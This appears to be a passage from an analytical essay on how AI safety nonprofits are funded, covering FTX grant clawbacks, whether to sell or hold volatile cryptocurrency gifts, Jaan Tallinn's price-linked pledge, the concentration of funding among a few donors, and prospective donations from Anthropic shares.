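The moral argument became less clear in 2024, when it emerged that FTX's customers would recover more than expected. In March the estate sold about two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That was more than two and a half times the roughly $333 million FTX had paid for them. Rising cryptocurrency prices and the discovery of missing assets also increased the recovery.

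Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that most customers would receive 118% of their claims under the repayment plan. Payments began in February 2025. But the estate valued each claim at prices from November 11, 2022, near the bottom of the market, according to McGrath's *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers* (2025). Bitcoin was then worth about $17,000. A customer who had held one bitcoin and received 118% of its value would get about $20,000, enough to buy back only about a fifth of a bitcoin at the later price of $96,000.

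Some of the money also went to people who had never been customers. Fortune reported that hedge funds and other investors bought claims for a few cents on the dollar soon after the collapse. By May 2024, buyers were offering slightly more than a claim's face value. A late repayment by a grantee could therefore benefit one of these investors rather than the customer who lost the deposit.

ARC had left open the possibility of reconsidering its decision to return the grant if customers were unexpectedly made whole. Early in 2024, FTX's lawyers told the court that they expected to repay customers in full. ARC nevertheless returned the grant, minus its legal and administrative costs, to the estate that year. ARC gave no reason, but full repayment at 2022 dollar values did not make every customer whole or remove the estate's legal claim.

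For most other grantees, the threat ended in November 2024, when the estate's two-year deadline to sue expired. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that American grantees were probably safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to pursue a small grant. Another grantee, no longer expecting a claim, donated the whole grant, split between GiveDirectly and a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

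## Handling volatile gifts and relying on more than one funder

MIRI kept a large part of its 2014 XRP as an investment but sold all of its 2021 MKR, although it could not spend most of the proceeds for years.

### Selling or holding

An organization that keeps $1 million of donated ether is in the same position as one that receives $1 million in cash and buys ether with it. Few boards would approve that purchase with money set aside for next year's salaries. A charity pays no tax when it sells the donated ether, so it has little reason to keep the ether if it would not have bought it.

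A loss also hurts an employer more than a gain of the same size helps it. Suppose an organization has enough cash for 12 months and tokens worth another 12, and the token is equally likely to rise or fall by 75%. If it sells the tokens, it has 24 months of runway. If it holds them, it has either 33 months or 15. The average is still 24, but with 15 months it may have to stop hiring and look for money, while the main benefit of having 33 is that it can delay its next fundraiser.

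The main argument for holding tokens is that a risky asset may have a higher expected return. Someone who cares about AI safety as a whole might accept the risk, because the field can survive one organization's bad luck. But the field already depends on cryptocurrency through its donors, so a charity that holds tokens increases the field's exposure to the same risk.

The 1,050 ETH given to MIRI was worth $4.38 million in May 2021 and would have been worth about $2.6 million, 40% less, at September 2026 prices. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn 2023) gives ether's lowest price in 2022 as $993.64, at which the gift was worth $1.04 million. That would have paid for a little over two months of MIRI's spending that year, compared with almost ten months at the original value.

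By contrast, $500,000 of XRP held since January 2014 would have been worth about $32 million in September 2026, or four years of MIRI's current budget. But MIRI would have had to leave the gift unspent for more than twelve years, including during the 2014 crash, and find other funding for the research that the gift supported.

Neither outcome shows which choice was prudent at the time. In January 2014 nobody could know that XRP would survive, and many tokens from that period are now nearly worthless. The result also depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Ether briefly traded above $4,800 in November 2021, so MIRI could have made about 15% by holding for six months and selling at the peak. It is fairer to ask whether MIRI could have afforded the losses that were plausible when it received the gift. In 2014 the XRP equaled nine months of MIRI's spending, so the case for selling was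 strong even though holding would have made far more money.

Faculty, a London company that builds machine learning systems, received two cryptocurrency gifts from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He gave it 350 ETH worth $434,000 in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins worth about $316,000 in March 2020, to work on the risks of AI systems, according to *Skype cofounder gifts cryptocurrency to AI startup Faculty* (Pratty, 2020). Faculty still held most of the cryptocurrency in November 2020, according to *Skype Co-founder Donates Bitcoin and Ethereum to UK AI Firm* (Coinspeaker, 2020). By then the bitcoin had more than doubled in value, while the ether had lost more than half. Faculty had paying customers and could wait, but a nonprofit that needed the 2018 gift for salaries could not have counted on a second gift to make up the loss.

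Some gifts, such as FLI's SHIB, are too large for the market to absorb at once. The organization can then set a schedule in advance, such as selling a tenth of the holding each week, so that it does not have to predict the price before every sale.

### Ways of smoothing income

Selling a gift fixes its value but does not affect when the next one arrives. A donor can release the money on a schedule, as the MKR donor did. This stops the recipient from expanding too fast after one good year, but it also keeps them from using the locked money in an emergency.

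A reserve target leaves the decision with the organization. MIRI now aims to hold two years of spending in reserve. In 2018, its rule was to raise enough each year to pay for the next. An organization that starts with one year's budget in reserve and follows this rule will always have one year's budget in reserve, however fast it grows. MIRI (2018) expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or $5.5 million at the top of its range. It had raised about $4.3 million by late November, so it set fundraising targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million to cover the difference. It considered the rule suitable partly because it had about 1.5 years of reserves. However, the rule requires an organization to raise a full year's budget even when donors are doing badly. A two-year target lets it raise less after a windfall and draw on the surplus later.

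Donor-advised funds, which FLI's sister foundation also used, smooth income only if their advisers hold money back for years when donations fall. Endaoment, which runs such funds for cryptocurrency holders, paid out 58% of its funds in 2023, compared with a national average of 22%. Its grants still fell by $4.9 million from the year before, to $13.2 million. Money in these accounts also loses value when the market falls if the sponsor has not sold the tokens.

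### Tallinn's pledge

Donors can also pledge an amount that depends on a token's price. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024, at a time when most of his wealth was in bitcoin and ether. He set the amount at 20,000 times ether's lowest price in the year. He counted only endpoint grants, which go to the organizations that will use the money, and excluded transfers to intermediaries.

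The figures come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021) and his reports for 2021 through 2024. For 2020 he reported only that he had given about twice his minimum.

| Year | Lowest ETH price | Minimum commitment | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
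| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | $51 million |

Because the formula used the year's lowest price, Tallinn could meet the commitment by selling 20,000 ETH on any day of the year, even if the price fell after he made the promise.

The formula also protected grantees in 2022, though partly by luck. Ether lost about two thirds of its value that year, but the minimum commitment rose by $5.5 million because the 2021 low came in January, before most of that year's boom. A pledge based on the year-end price would have fallen as much as ether did. If ether had dropped to $100, Tallinn would have owed only $2 million. Grantees could not know the minimum until the year was over, so the pledge was of limited use for budgeting.

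Tallinn exceeded the minimum every year, giving about $140 million from 2021 to 2024 against a commitment of $100 million. In his 2021 report he warned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes most of his grants, could not handle the sums by itself if the price held. He also mentioned a large charitable project that he might count later. A donor's giving can therefore be steadier than the market simply because grants take time to make.

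Tallinn's pledge ended in 2024. He gave more than $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to SFF's round that year, but grantees no longer have a published formula for his giving.

### The argument for several funders

All these methods deal with changes in how much a donor's gift is worth. They help less when the donor leaves altogether. The usual advice for that risk is to have several funders, and it rests on four premises:

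1. Any funder may stop giving for reasons unrelated to the grantee's work.
2. Losing a large part of a budget at once does more harm than losing the same amount in small pieces, because the organization has to dismiss staff before it can find new money.
3. Different funders seldom leave at the same time.
4. Extra funders cost less to find and keep than the protection is worth.

FTX's collapse is good evidence for the first premise, and Lightcone Infrastructure's budget cut is some evidence for the second. The other two premises are easier to dispute.

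Suppose one funder supplies 60% of an organization's budget and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. The organization could instead have four funders, each supplying 15% and each with an independent 10% chance of leaving per year.

| | One funder of 60% | Four funders of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 6% of budget | 6% of budget |
| Chance of losing at least one funder | 10% | 34% |
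| Chance of losing 30% of budget or more | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of losing the whole 60% | 10% | 0.01% |

With four funders, the organization is more likely to lose a funder, but it can usually cope with the loss. Reserves equal to one year's budget would cover a 60% shortfall for 20 months and a 15% shortfall for 80 months, which is plenty of time to find a replacement.

Most of this protection disappears if all four funders hold the same kind of asset. If they leave only when that asset crashes, and it has a 10% chance of crashing, the chance of losing all four is 10% again. Even partial overlap removes most of the protection. If a shared crash has a 5% chance of removing all four, and each has about a 5% chance of leaving for its own reasons, the chance of losing the whole 60% in a year is about 5%, which is 500 times the chance with independent funders.

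Funders with different assets can also take losses at the same time, as FTX and Open Philanthropy did in 2022. Open Philanthropy had expected to increase its support for charities recommended by GiveWell by $200 million that year. According to its *Update on our planned allocation* (2022), it raised that support by only $50 million "due to reductions in our asset base".

### Objections and their force

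Many organizations cannot find four large funders, and small donors are a poor substitute. Longview Philanthropy is closing its public fund for AI and other catastrophic risks, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That total was less than 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving gave that year.

An organization's funders may all get their money from the same people. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individual researchers, received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 through SFF at the end of 2021. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, its chair, Bergal, guessed that smaller donors' gifts "will be insufficient to support our grantmaking". A researcher with grants from the fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF would therefore have depended heavily on two fortunes. The overlap has since grown, because Dustin Moskovitz, who already supplies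 most of Coefficient's money, is funding $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026. Tallinn is funding the other $34 million.

Smaller donors may also follow the largest one. They rarely have time to evaluate technical research, so they may treat a grant from Coefficient as a recommendation and its withdrawal as a warning. Matching grants can also make one funding source depend on another, because an organization that raises less from the public receives less from the matching funder.

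Fundraising takes time from senior staff, who are often also the senior researchers. Each funder has its own application, deadlines and reports. For a group of three people, a fourth funder may take more work than it is worth, and a larger reserve may be an easier form of protection. An organization with dozens of employees can spread the work more easily. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. Having several supporters gives an organization more protection when they split the cost more evenly.

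Since FTX's collapse, some funders have encouraged organizations to diversify their funding. SFF began offering matching pledges in its 2025 round, which Tallinn called an experiment to help applicants "fundraise more widely, as SFF funds are getting ridiculously contested". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads the Wild Animal Initiative, said in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Funding figures for AI safety show that this is hard to do in practice.

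### Funder concentration in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, estimates how much each major funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The shares below are percentages of the bulletin's listed totals, about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
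| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
| SFF | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Others | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

These shares are rough. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks, and without that $85 million its share for 2025 would be 67%. The $1 billion for 2026 likewise covers all catastrophic risks. SFF's share is slightly too high because only about 86% of its 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The table leaves out FLI, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

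On any of these counts, Coefficient gave at least about two thirds of the listed money in 2025. Its share should fall in 2026 even though its giving more than doubles. But much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a big stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1. Without the foundation's expected $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. According to the bulletin's July 2026 edition, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The growth has come mostly from longtime funders giving more.

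### Giving from Anthropic shares

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its founders and many of its employees have promised large donations, which could give AI safety organizations many new donors, but they would all hold the same stock.

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of money. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company matches with up to three shares for each one pledged. The seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and the founders have not chosen recipients.

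The Public Benefit Fund's stake, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading, when the share price was $95. Two trading days later the shares closed at $87.64 and the total was about $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, almost as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. *From Carnegie to Claude* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that in October AFP had put the fund's stake alone at around $100 billion if the company reached a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion. At $87.64 the stake was worth $74 billion.

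Little of this money can reach charities soon. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for much of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Its stake is nearly as large as the 980 million shares sold in the listing, so selling it all quickly would push the price down. Shares that employees put into donor-advised funds can stay there, because those funds have no yearly payout requirement. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic's filing calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

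Some funders are already acting on the expected money. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more future funding for such work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said Coefficient might grow a lot because it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". That makes sense if the new money arrives, since a grantmaker that waits will have done too little in the meantime. A research group with a year of reserves has less room for error. It would be safer leaving the pledges out of its budget until it has the cash, as MIRI did with surprise gifts in 2017.

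Some existing funders also have financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, although he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, Pollard reported. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply, its employees, Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit, and Tallinn could all have less to give in the same year.

Organizations may also hesitate to criticize a company whose shares pay for their work. A group that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities might get half its budget from Anthropic employees, and a harsh report could offend those donors and lower the value of their pledges. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The concern is reasonable, but employees who give individually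 don't necessarily share the company's views, and some may want to fund criticism of it.

Funders have tried to limit such conflicts. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would keep no stake in the AI companies it invests in. It donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its funding of AI policy does not depend on their value. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. A research group that adopted the same rule would be freer to criticize Anthropic. But it would also give up what may become the field's largest new source of money, and would probably depend more on Coefficient.
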